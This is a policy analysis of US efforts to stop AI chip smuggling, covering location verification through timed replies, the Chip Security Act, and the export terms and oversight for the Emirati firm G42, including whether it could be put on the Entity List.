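IAPS points out that most academic work on locating computers ignores owners who try to deceive the system. The smallest location errors are therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work against smugglers.

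A location estimate with an error of 32 km is accurate enough to detect diversion to China, but it might not distinguish a data center in Johor from one in Singapore. It would not show that an operator had moved its chips to another company's building across town, which could be an unlicensed in-country transfer. An inspector would have to find that kind of move.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that timed replies, backed up by physical inspections, are the most feasible approach. Its researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only those two passed. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In none of them did inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies, as one of the researchers explained in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

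The simulation is a good argument for using timed replies as a first check, though its results depend on the researchers' assumptions about smugglers. CSET warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's "significant shortcomings." It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that would not prove where every chip is.

Avellar and Grunewald discuss another option for chips that are offline or cannot sign a reply. An official picks a serial number at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip in Shenzhen would have trouble reaching the embassy in Kuala Lumpur in time. They rate this method highly effective, but CSET considers mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. Embassy staff would have to recognize a replica or a chip with a false serial number, the same problem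 the Super Micro auditors had.

### The limits of knowing the location

Like an inspection, a timed reply does not show whose model a chip is training. If the operator in Johor rented 1,000 H100s to a company in Hangzhou, every chip would still reply to the Singapore server within 2 milliseconds. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises this objection, giving the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or running jobs for an intermediary with ties to China.

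This is a good argument against relying on location checks alone, but a weaker one against using them at all, because smugglers do physically move chips to China and a timed reply would make that harder. If location checks succeed, they will probably push some Chinese customers from smuggling chips to renting them. Checks on who uses a data center would then matter more.

For the same reason, location verification would help only a little with G42. It could provide regular evidence that the company had not shipped its chips to China, but it could not show whether the company had shared software or know-how with Chinese partners.

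### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as optional software for data-center operators to monitor the health of their GPUs, including temperature and power use. The customer installs a program that reports to Nvidia's cloud service. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers also gives a rough location, about as precise as that from other internet-based services (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, republished by The Standard).

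On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Operators will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It apparently remains optional for other customers. A Gulf firm that rents out computing power could fall under the requirement, but Nvidia has not published a list of the companies covered.

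Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date and has not said what will happen to operators that refuse. If Nvidia stops supplying those operators, they will have a strong reason to comply, but the requirement would have little effect on an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia says the software supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but that attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Attestation is signed proof that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its setup. Without it, reports from H200s, which appear in several of the smuggling cases, are much easier to fake.

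Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it could lose a large customer by reporting missing chips. Super Micro was in a similar position when it audited Company-1. CSET recommends having a third party certified by BIS run the servers, which would be better.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exporters to equip advanced chips with security mechanisms and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the House version in March 2026.

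The committee's text does not necessarily require timed replies, because the Commerce Department could comply by ordering more inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Commerce would choose the mechanism, and would have up to a year after the bill became law to require one that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable".

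This flexibility makes sense while the technology is new, and CSET also recommends letting companies try different methods at first. But it makes the bill weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so operators could prepare for them. Commerce could fix that by requiring short-notice visits in its rules.

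In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

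Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account. Its own product supports him, though, because Nvidia can hardly call the idea infeasible when it collects location data from 100,000 GPUs. The association's word "untested" was fairer, since nobody has published a large trial in which skilled people tried to cheat the system.

Supporters have attached the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators released a common text on December 8. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*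 (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on December 9 and then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days. The Chip Security Act was not law as of December 9. If it passes and Commerce uses the full year that the March text allowed, exporters may not have to comply until the end of 2027.

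### Security, privacy and lost sales

Adding a function to a chip can create a new way to attack it. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what the function can do. It only has to receive a number, sign it and send it back, so it doesn't need access to the customer's data or models. IAPS thinks Nvidia's and AMD's chips already have suitable security hardware, so a firmware update would probably be enough to add the function.

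An owner determined to cheat could, for example, interfere with the timing, steal keys or take over a server. IAPS expects the method to deter companies that fear being caught, and mainly to raise costs for governments that don't care whether they are. Deterrence is still useful because most of the alleged smugglers went to great lengths to avoid detection.

A chip's location can be verified with little loss of privacy. The timing shows only the chip's rough location, not what the chip is doing. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a chip could even measure its own distance from the server and report only that it was in an allowed area. Nvidia's software collects much more because it also monitors how operators use their GPUs, but a government that wanted only to verify location could ask for less data.

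The commercial objection is that foreign customers may buy from someone else if American chips report back to an American company. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that location checks would increase sales because BIS could approve exports that it would otherwise refuse for fear of smuggling. This is plausible for Malaysia or the UAE, where buyers need licenses and a location check could help them get one. A buyer in Norway usually needs no license, so it would get the extra monitoring and nothing in return. The benefit also depends on BIS relaxing its policy, which the bill cannot guarantee.

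Sam Winter-Levy, an analyst quoted by Transformer, argued that location verification makes sense only if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that the government might soon stop wanting to. BIS's approval of more than 879,000 chips for China supports that second claim, but the remote-access rule of November 2026 and the defense bill suggest that the government still wants to restrict access.

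The most serious accusation came from China, whose internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software that December, it told CNBC that "there is no kill switch", according to a report republished by Vietnam Star.

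The Chinese regulator has not published technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. A signed reply to a timing message would not be a backdoor, since it gives nobody control of the chip and the owner can know exactly what it does. But foreign buyers have some reason to worry about features that could be added later. IAPS itself discusses "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or slows down if it cannot verify its location. The same keys and regular check-ins could support that feature.

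A promise from Nvidia may not reassure those buyers, because a later law could require the company to break it. Congress could help by barring the use of location checks to disable chips, and Nvidia could let outside experts examine the relevant firmware. Those steps might satisfy buyers in partner states, but probably not the Chinese government, because it already wants its companies to use domestic chips and benefits from their distrust of American ones.

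## On what terms does G42 now receive chips, and who checks?

Since July 10, 2026, G42 has been able to buy advanced American AI chips for its data centers in the UAE without a license or a cap on the number. The permission ends on April 6, 2027 unless BIS extends it.

### The framework of May 2025

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text, a few paragraphs long, as *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). The United States agreed to support a 1-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which would meet "robust US security standards". The governments also agreed to make Emirati investment in the United States easier and to set up a working group within 30 days. The text does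 not specify a number of chips or mention China.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers. The computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". (Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.) The release does not explain who would approve the other providers, or on what grounds.

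Neither document contains the best-known chip figures. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get 20%, or 100,000 a year, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. The agreement was not a license and did not authorize anyone to ship chips, although House Oversight Democrats described the 500,000 chips as exports that Trump had approved when they asked for an investigation in February 2026.

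### The license of November 2025

The first licenses, in October 2025, covered only American companies in the UAE, such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 was still negotiating with Commerce, and that the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States in return for the first approvals. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says that Commerce reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges before authorizing sales. Such investment doesn't make diversion less likely, though it may be a good reason to want a deal.

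G42 got its own approval in November. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's newest chips at the time. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not publish.

| Stage | Chips for G42 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
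| Announced, May 2025 | 100,000 a year | Press reports of a preliminary agreement |
| Licensed, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent | Commerce statement |
| Delivered before July 2026 | A "first batch" of unknown size | Just Security |
| Allowed since July 10, 2026 | No limit until April 6, 2027 | BIS rule |

Even the licensed figure is ambiguous, because Nvidia's GB300 module combines two GPUs with an ordinary processor, and Commerce did not specify whether it was counting modules or GPUs. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, which is consistent with Commerce counting GPUs. But G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. That would be consistent with Commerce counting modules,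 unless chips licensed to American companies use half of that capacity.

Even the lower count, 35,000 GPUs with a TPP of 54,000 each, totals about 1.9 billion TPP. That is 2.4 times what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to most countries through 2027.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, replaced individual licenses for G42. It moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and into A:5, a group of close export-control partners.

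For most countries, that move would have ended the license requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only the recipients listed in the new Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. Any other Emirati company still needs a license to receive even one H100.

| Approved entities | AI chips without a license | Other sensitive goods | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
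| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

Core42 is G42's cloud subsidiary. The "other sensitive goods" include some military and space equipment, available under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. The law firm Steptoe points out that G42 and Core42 cannot use this exception. BIS also said it intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 co-owns. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that MGX still needs a license.

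The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list, but the nominal buyer and any intermediary do not have to be. In the American smuggling cases, smugglers often diverted chips through a reseller or freight company in one of these roles, so a supplier should still ask why one is handling a shipment for G42. The supplier could not use the published list to check the delivery address, because BIS left G42's and Core42's addresses blank.

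"All end users" probably does not include G42's cloud customers. The EAR define an end user as someone who receives an item and ultimately uses it, and a cloud customer never receives the chip. BIS has also long treated cloud computing as something other than an export. BIS could easily have made the exclusion explicit, but it did not. If the phrase did cover cloud customers, G42 could rent its license-free chips only to the other entities on the list.

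Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments have no stated role, though they do have one in ordinary licensing and the validated end-user program.

### The controls that still apply

Being on the list does not exempt G42 from Part 744 of the EAR, which restricts particular end uses and end users. G42 still cannot pass chips to a company on the Entity List without a license. Morgan Lewis adds that the rules still prohibit conspiracy, evasion, helping someone else commit a violation, and dealing in an item while knowing of a violation involving it.

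Section 744.24, the November 2026 limit on remote access by Chinese companies, is also in Part 744, so on a plain reading it applies to G42's license-free chips. If G42 ordered 10,000 B300s and planned to rent 1,000 of them to a developer in Shanghai, the order would need a license, because the limit is about 222 of those chips. If it planned to rent out only 200, this rule would not require one.

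The terms were looser between July and November. Just Security warned in July that the limits on remote use by China had been conditions of export licenses, which G42 no longer needed. The November rule partly addresses that concern. But the ban on Chinese users in Microsoft's 2024 license, as Axios described it, applied to any amount of computing, whereas G42 can now rent a Chinese company a useful amount without asking BIS, though there is no public evidence that it does.

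The conditions on chips that G42 already had may also have lapsed. The EAR generally release a company from a license's conditions once the same goods no longer need a license, so the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" of November 2025 may have ended when the license requirement did. G42 and the US government may have kept them in force through a separate agreement, but neither has published one.

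### Becoming a "U.S. company"

BIS explained in the rule's introduction that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status. The binding text omits this condition and provides only that the authorization expires on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Read literally, G42 keeps its status after that date if BIS extends it and loses it otherwise, whether or not G42 has become a U.S. company.

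BIS did not define a US company either, as Morgan Lewis notes. There are at least three possible meanings:

- **Incorporation.** G42 could set up a holding company in the United States, which would take lawyers a few weeks and need not change who runs the business.
- **Headquarters.** Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* reads the condition this way. G42 would presumably have to move its senior management.
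- **Ownership.** Just Security reports that Emirati officials have promised a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors".

The ownership version would be the hardest for Abu Dhabi to accept, but G42 has at least looked into it. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. Days later, it reported that G42 was considering selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to protect its access to chips, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*.

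Bloomberg's sources also mentioned a new company in the United States as an alternative. TNW reports that G42 had made no final decision and told Bloomberg it does not comment on confidential discussions. No buyer or price is public.

G42 can also apply to keep its status. BIS would judge the application case by case, considering US security interests and the company's compliance record. An Emirati company with a good record could therefore keep its status without selling any shares, so the condition is less strict than the phrase "become U.S. companies" suggests.

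### Would American owners prevent diversion?

An American owner would help most with enforcement, because American courts and prosecutors can act much more easily against a parent company in the United States than against a private company in Abu Dhabi.

However, a company's nationality alone is poor protection against diversion, since many of the smuggling cases involve American companies. G42 also already has two American shareholders, Microsoft and Silver Lake.

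The effect would depend on what the new owners controlled. If American pension funds bought 51% of G42's shares but Sheikh Tahnoon kept most of the votes and the right to appoint the chief executive, the same people would still choose G42's customers. If an American cloud company bought the same stake and took over customer screening and usage logs, it could find a disguised Chinese customer. But the cloud company would also want to fill the data centers, so someone else would still need to check its screening.

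The controls on G42 could loosen if it moved its headquarters to the United States. BIS's approval of a US-headquartered AI company extends to its subsidiaries, and the eight approvals on the list have no expiry date. A G42 headquartered in Virginia could perhaps also receive chips in Johor without a license under the November rule's exemption for US-headquartered companies.

### Who checks the safeguards?

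G42's main safeguard is its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security controls for the data centers that hold advanced American chips. G42 says it developed the system under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. The controls include staff screening, limits on who can enter or log in, continuous monitoring, and separation from other systems. They follow principles from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalog of security measures.

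Semafor reports that G42 uses only Western hardware in these data centers and does not allow Chinese nationals to work there. The computing equipment is physically separate from the security cameras and cooling, so that an intruder cannot use a poorly secured camera to get into a server. The system also monitors changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a very large model. This monitoring is the most relevant measure for detecting hidden Chinese customers, but G42 itself reads the data, and a smaller training run might not stand out.

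G42 says the system is approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) calls it "US government-validated" and treats it as a model for other operators. The paper discloses that the consultants who wrote it helped design and implement the system while working for another firm, so their praise is not independent. Neither Commerce nor G42 has published an audit.

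Alvarez & Marsal also describes a different arrangement at KAUST, a Saudi university with a large supercomputer. There, the firm itself oversees compliance with the export license as a security consultant approved by Commerce. Outside oversight is better than leaving it to the operator, but consultants have a reason to keep their clients happy, and the paper lists conflict-of-interest rules among the questions still to settle. G42's description of its own system does not name an outside auditor.

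The more ambitious plan, the "common operating picture", would continuously show where G42's chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about access to G42's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He described it as a voluntary pilot that would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users.

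It was unclear how much of this existed. In November 2025, G42 wrote that its chip license "builds on a common operating picture" developed with the United States. Three months later, it announced its "intent to develop and implement" one. After a meeting of the US-UAE working group on March 26, 2026, the State Department said the Regulated Technology Environment was "already operational", but that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" a common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Although G42 may have meant something looser by the phrase in November, Congress heard about the transparency before the system had been built.

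Even a finished system would have trouble establishing what customers do. Alvarez & Marsal write that verifying end use "remains only partially solved". An operator can inspect the inputs and outputs of a customer's programs, which conflicts with confidentiality and data-protection laws, or try to infer the use from workload patterns. The paper also warns about "vicarious use", which includes renting through a reseller.

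Microsoft can also check on G42, because the 2024 deal gave it the right to audit how G42 uses its technology, according to TNW. These audits could reveal a lot. But Microsoft already has a conflict of interest, which would get worse if it joined the American companies buying a majority stake, because it would then be auditing a business it partly controlled.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in the Federal Register that it has an export control officer in the UAE and works closely with the Emirati authorities. The UAE is a major trading hub, so AI chips are only part of the officer's job. BIS does not publish how often it has visited G42 or what it found.

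The war with Iran has made inspections harder. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, and Amazon's servers in the two countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, according to Just Security. Site visits are more dangerous during a war, and a dishonest operator could claim that missing servers were destroyed in a strike.

| Safeguard | Who checks | What is public | What an outsider can confirm |
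|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated Technology Environment | G42, with BIS oversight of unknown frequency | A general description | That the State Department calls it operational |
| Common operating picture | US officials, once it exists | A plan | That the two sides have discussed it |
| Agreement with Microsoft | Microsoft | The subjects it covers, but not the text | The investment and the board seat |
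| US-UAE framework | A joint working group | A short text and summaries of meetings | That the group has met |
| BIS officer in the UAE | BIS, with Emirati consent | That there is one | Nothing about visits to G42 |

An outsider therefore has to trust G42, Microsoft or one of the two governments for almost everything that matters. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a data center's security would help intruders. But BIS could publish the number of chips delivered, the dates of its inspections and whether every sampled serial number matched without helping them.

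Sellers may do some of the checking too. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects Nvidia to pay more attention to end-use checks in the Gulf after its change of leadership (Hancock, 2026, in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). But a seller that doesn't have to apply for a license has less reason to collect detailed information about G42's plans.

### The case for the terms

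BIS justified the July rule mainly by citing the UAE's value as a partner. The United States made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and BIS credited it with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own export-control system. Only the export-control system bears directly on diversion, although the UAE's dependence on American military help gives it another reason not to let G42 cheat.

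Supporters also want to keep Chinese technology out of the region. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes the Gulf deals as a way to build the region's digital infrastructure on American technology, open new markets and influence the rules for AI. China is competing for the same customers. In April 2026 Huawei's cloud business extended its AI model service to nine more countries, including the UAE, according to Alvarez & Marsal. The expansion shows that the UAE has an alternative to American technology, but also that American chip sales have not kept Huawei out.

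A third argument is that G42 has accepted more scrutiny than most data-center operators. Helberg said the UAE had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions involving China, and that the United States has such concerns about the "vast majority" of its partners. If other companies adopted a system that showed the US government where every chip was, American officials would know more than they do from licenses and occasional visits. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the arrangement a "gold standard", which is premature while the most important part is still only planned.

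### The case against them

Critics object most to the loss of license review. Under a license, BIS learns the quantity and the site before the chips ship, and can refuse the next shipment if the last one raised questions. For nine months, BIS has given up this review for G42. Just Security argues that the US government now has less visibility and less legal authority in the Gulf, which may also make it harder to protect the weights of American models there from theft.

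Its description of G42's access as "near-unfettered" is too strong, since the exemption covers only the UAE, expires soon and leaves Part 744 in place. The expiry date in particular gives Washington real influence over G42 until April. But BIS could have kept the exemption and added conditions to the list, such as regular reports on large customers and short-notice inspections. G42 says it already has the systems to comply, so those conditions would have meant little extra work for it.

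It is also unclear what the United States got in return. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. A year earlier, Lawfare had suggested several things to ask for, including limits on Gulf investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. It noted that TAMM, an Emirati government services platform, ran on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud. The United States could have asked for TAMM to be moved to another provider, and outsiders could have verified the move.

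Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, made a similar complaint to Lutnick on August 19, 2026. They wrote that Commerce had provided no evidence that the UAE had cut off AI cooperation with China, and asked for any unpublished agreements with the Emirati government (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026)). Their letter wrongly says that countries in groups D:3 and D:4 are subject to US arms embargoes. The group for embargoed countries is D:5. Their request is still a good one, because without the agreements nobody outside the two governments can tell what the UAE promised.

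Other countries will probably ask for the same treatment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be a template for other partners. If Saudi Arabia gets similar terms, BIS will have to monitor another large buyer without reviewing its orders first.

### The World Liberty Financial allegation

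Some critics suspect that a business deal with Trump's family influenced the chip decisions. Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons had co-founded. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later.

According to House Oversight Democrats, about $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities, and $31 million to entities affiliated with Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy. G42's chief executive and general counsel took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board. MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shortly before the chip framework. Senate Banking Committee Democrats, citing Bloomberg, wrote that interest on the assets backing that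 currency could bring the Trump family about $30 million a year.

Officials have rejected parts of the allegation. Helberg told the House committee in February that the allegation wrongly assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. He said the United States wants to export AI chips, and that to the best of his knowledge G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Kessler testified in July that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. Kamlager-Dove says Kessler did not answer whether Lutnick had. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

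The president's family received money from a company linked to the chairman of a firm that needed the administration's approval. The payments create a serious conflict of interest whether or not they changed a decision. The timing makes influence possible but does not prove it.

The Saudi firm Humain received the same approval as G42 on the same day, and the allegation does not involve a Saudi stake in World Liberty. This suggests the administration might have licensed G42's 35,000 chips anyway. The comparison is less useful for explaining the July 2026 rule, which favored the UAE over Saudi Arabia. The UAE's support in the Iran war could explain that preference, and so could the family's financial ties.

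Records showing who proposed the July rule and whether the Defense, State and Energy departments agreed to it would be much better evidence than the timing. The House Democrats asked Lutnick to provide them by September 2, 2026.

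## Why is putting a partner country's AI firm on the Entity List contested?

BIS could end G42's license-free access in a day by putting the company on the Entity List, because G42's approval does not exempt it from the restrictions on listed parties. Mike Gallagher asked Commerce to consider listing G42 in January 2024, but Commerce did not list it. The legal standard is low, so BIS probably could. It is less clear whether a listing would keep more computing power from the Chinese military than the arrangements it would replace.

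### How a company gets on the list

The End-User Review Committee decides which firms go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, and its other regular members are State, Defense and Energy. The Treasury joins where appropriate. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member can propose adding a firm, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to postpone.

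Adding a company to the Entity List takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. If four departments vote, three can list G42, and any one of the four can then keep it listed. A department that loses a vote can appeal to the higher bodies that settle license disputes, where a majority is enough, so Commerce could still win a removal over the Defense Department's objection. The company can ask for removal but cannot appeal a refusal.

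The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires the committee to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted, is acting or poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard resembles the one American courts apply when police briefly stop a suspect. Officials must be able to state specific facts, but they need far less evidence than a conviction requires.

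A company can be put on the Entity List for conduct that isn't illegal. The regulation's examples include supplying parts or money for conventional weapons contrary to US interests, obstructing an end-use check, and conduct that raises a risk of violating the EAR. A company can also be listed because of circumstances outside its control, such as a government that keeps preventing end-use checks.

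The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't have to warn a company or invite comments before listing it. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), which covered 12 companies and institutes, took effect on March 25, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Goods already on their way had until April 24 to arrive. Export-control law also excludes these decisions from the ordinary court review of agency actions.

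There is good reason to keep a planned listing secret, because signs of coming controls may let Chinese firms stockpile equipment, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But secrecy also means that a partner government may learn its leading AI company is on the Entity List at about the same time as everyone else.

### What a listing does to suppliers

The committee sets the license terms for each listed entity. Recent listings of computing companies require a license for everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary American software and spare parts as well as GPUs. BIS reviews applications for these licenses with a presumption of denial. The requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user.

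Suppliers often pull back further than the law requires. BIS considers transactions "of any nature" with a listed company to carry a red flag, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), so a bank or a maker of cooling equipment may decide that the customer isn't worth the trouble.

A listing would mainly stop G42 from expanding, since the company would keep the chips it already has. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year measured at an American supercomputing center, a cluster of 35,000 GPUs would lose only about 160 a year. G42 could therefore keep most of its existing chips running for years, though updates and repairs would become harder.

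Listing G42 could also disrupt American companies in Abu Dhabi, because G42 is building the campus where they are supposed to operate data centers. If G42 took delivery of servers there on an American company's behalf, it would be a party to the transaction, so the delivery would need a license.

### The Affiliates Rule

As of early December 2026, a listing covers the named company and its branches in the same country, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. If BIS listed only G42, an exporter could still supply its subsidiary Core42.

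BIS tried to change this with the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The rule extends a listing to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. BIS adds their stakes together, so the rule covers a company owned 35% by one listed company and 15% by another, and the stricter of the two owners' restrictions applies.

The rule also applies down a chain of companies, which can produce odd results. The table uses imaginary companies in Abu Dhabi, with Huawei and a BGI unit as the owners on the Entity List.

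| Company | Effective share held by listed parties | Covered automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture owned 35% by Huawei and 15% by the BGI unit | 50% | Yes |
| Company owned 50% by that joint venture | 25% | Yes |
| Company owned 49% by Huawei, which also chooses its chief executive | 49% | No, but a red flag |
| Emirati-owned company that buys all its servers from Huawei | 0% | No |
| Emirati-owned company whose chief executive has worked with Huawei for years | 0% | No |

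G42 resembles the last two. None of its known owners is Chinese, so as far as the public record shows, listed Chinese companies own none of it. G42's past investments in China would not have counted either, because the rule depends only on who owns a company.

BIS recognized that ownership isn't the only kind of influence. Under the rule, exporters should treat a large minority stake, shared directors or other signs of control as a red flag, and the committee can still list a company by name if it falls below the 50% threshold. But an exporter may find no sign of control when the influence comes from a supply contract or a personal friendship.

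An exporter can also break the rule without knowing who owns the customer, whereas many other export controls depend on what the seller knew. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce license applications by only 245, possibly because it expected many exporters to drop affected customers instead of applying.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, after the United States and China agreed to a trade truce. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) scheduled the rule to return automatically a year later, but BIS has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

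If the rule returns, listing G42 would also restrict every foreign company that G42 owns at least half of, without BIS having to name each one. The restrictions would not reach its parent, Royal Group, or sister companies such as Lunate, because the rule applies only to companies below the listed one in the ownership chain.

### Would G42 meet the standard?

Past business with Huawei is by itself a weak ground for listing a firm. G42 bought Huawei equipment lawfully, as did phone companies across Europe, and BIS has not listed those companies for it. The regulation covers past activity only if it was against US interests.

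The reported 2022 intelligence about G42 technology in Chinese missiles would be a much stronger ground for listing G42. If the Financial Times described the intelligence accurately, it would probably give the committee reasonable cause, even if G42 broke no law and there is no proof it knew what the technology was for. But an allegation about 2022 is weaker evidence of what G42 will do in 2027, especially since the company has replaced its Huawei equipment and accepted American scrutiny.

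G42's current ties to Chinese companies matter more if they give those companies access to its systems. For example, a contract that lets Huawei engineers log in to a data center would be more worrying than a small shareholding in a Chinese retailer. There is little public information about these ties beyond Jacob Helberg's assurance to Congress that he believed G42 had cut them.

BIS can also act on future risk alone. It could point to the size of G42's data centers, its past partners and the difficulty of knowing who its customers are. Only the past partners set G42 apart from other large cloud companies, so a listing based on risk would need some further fact about G42 itself, such as an unexplained customer or a false answer to an inspector.

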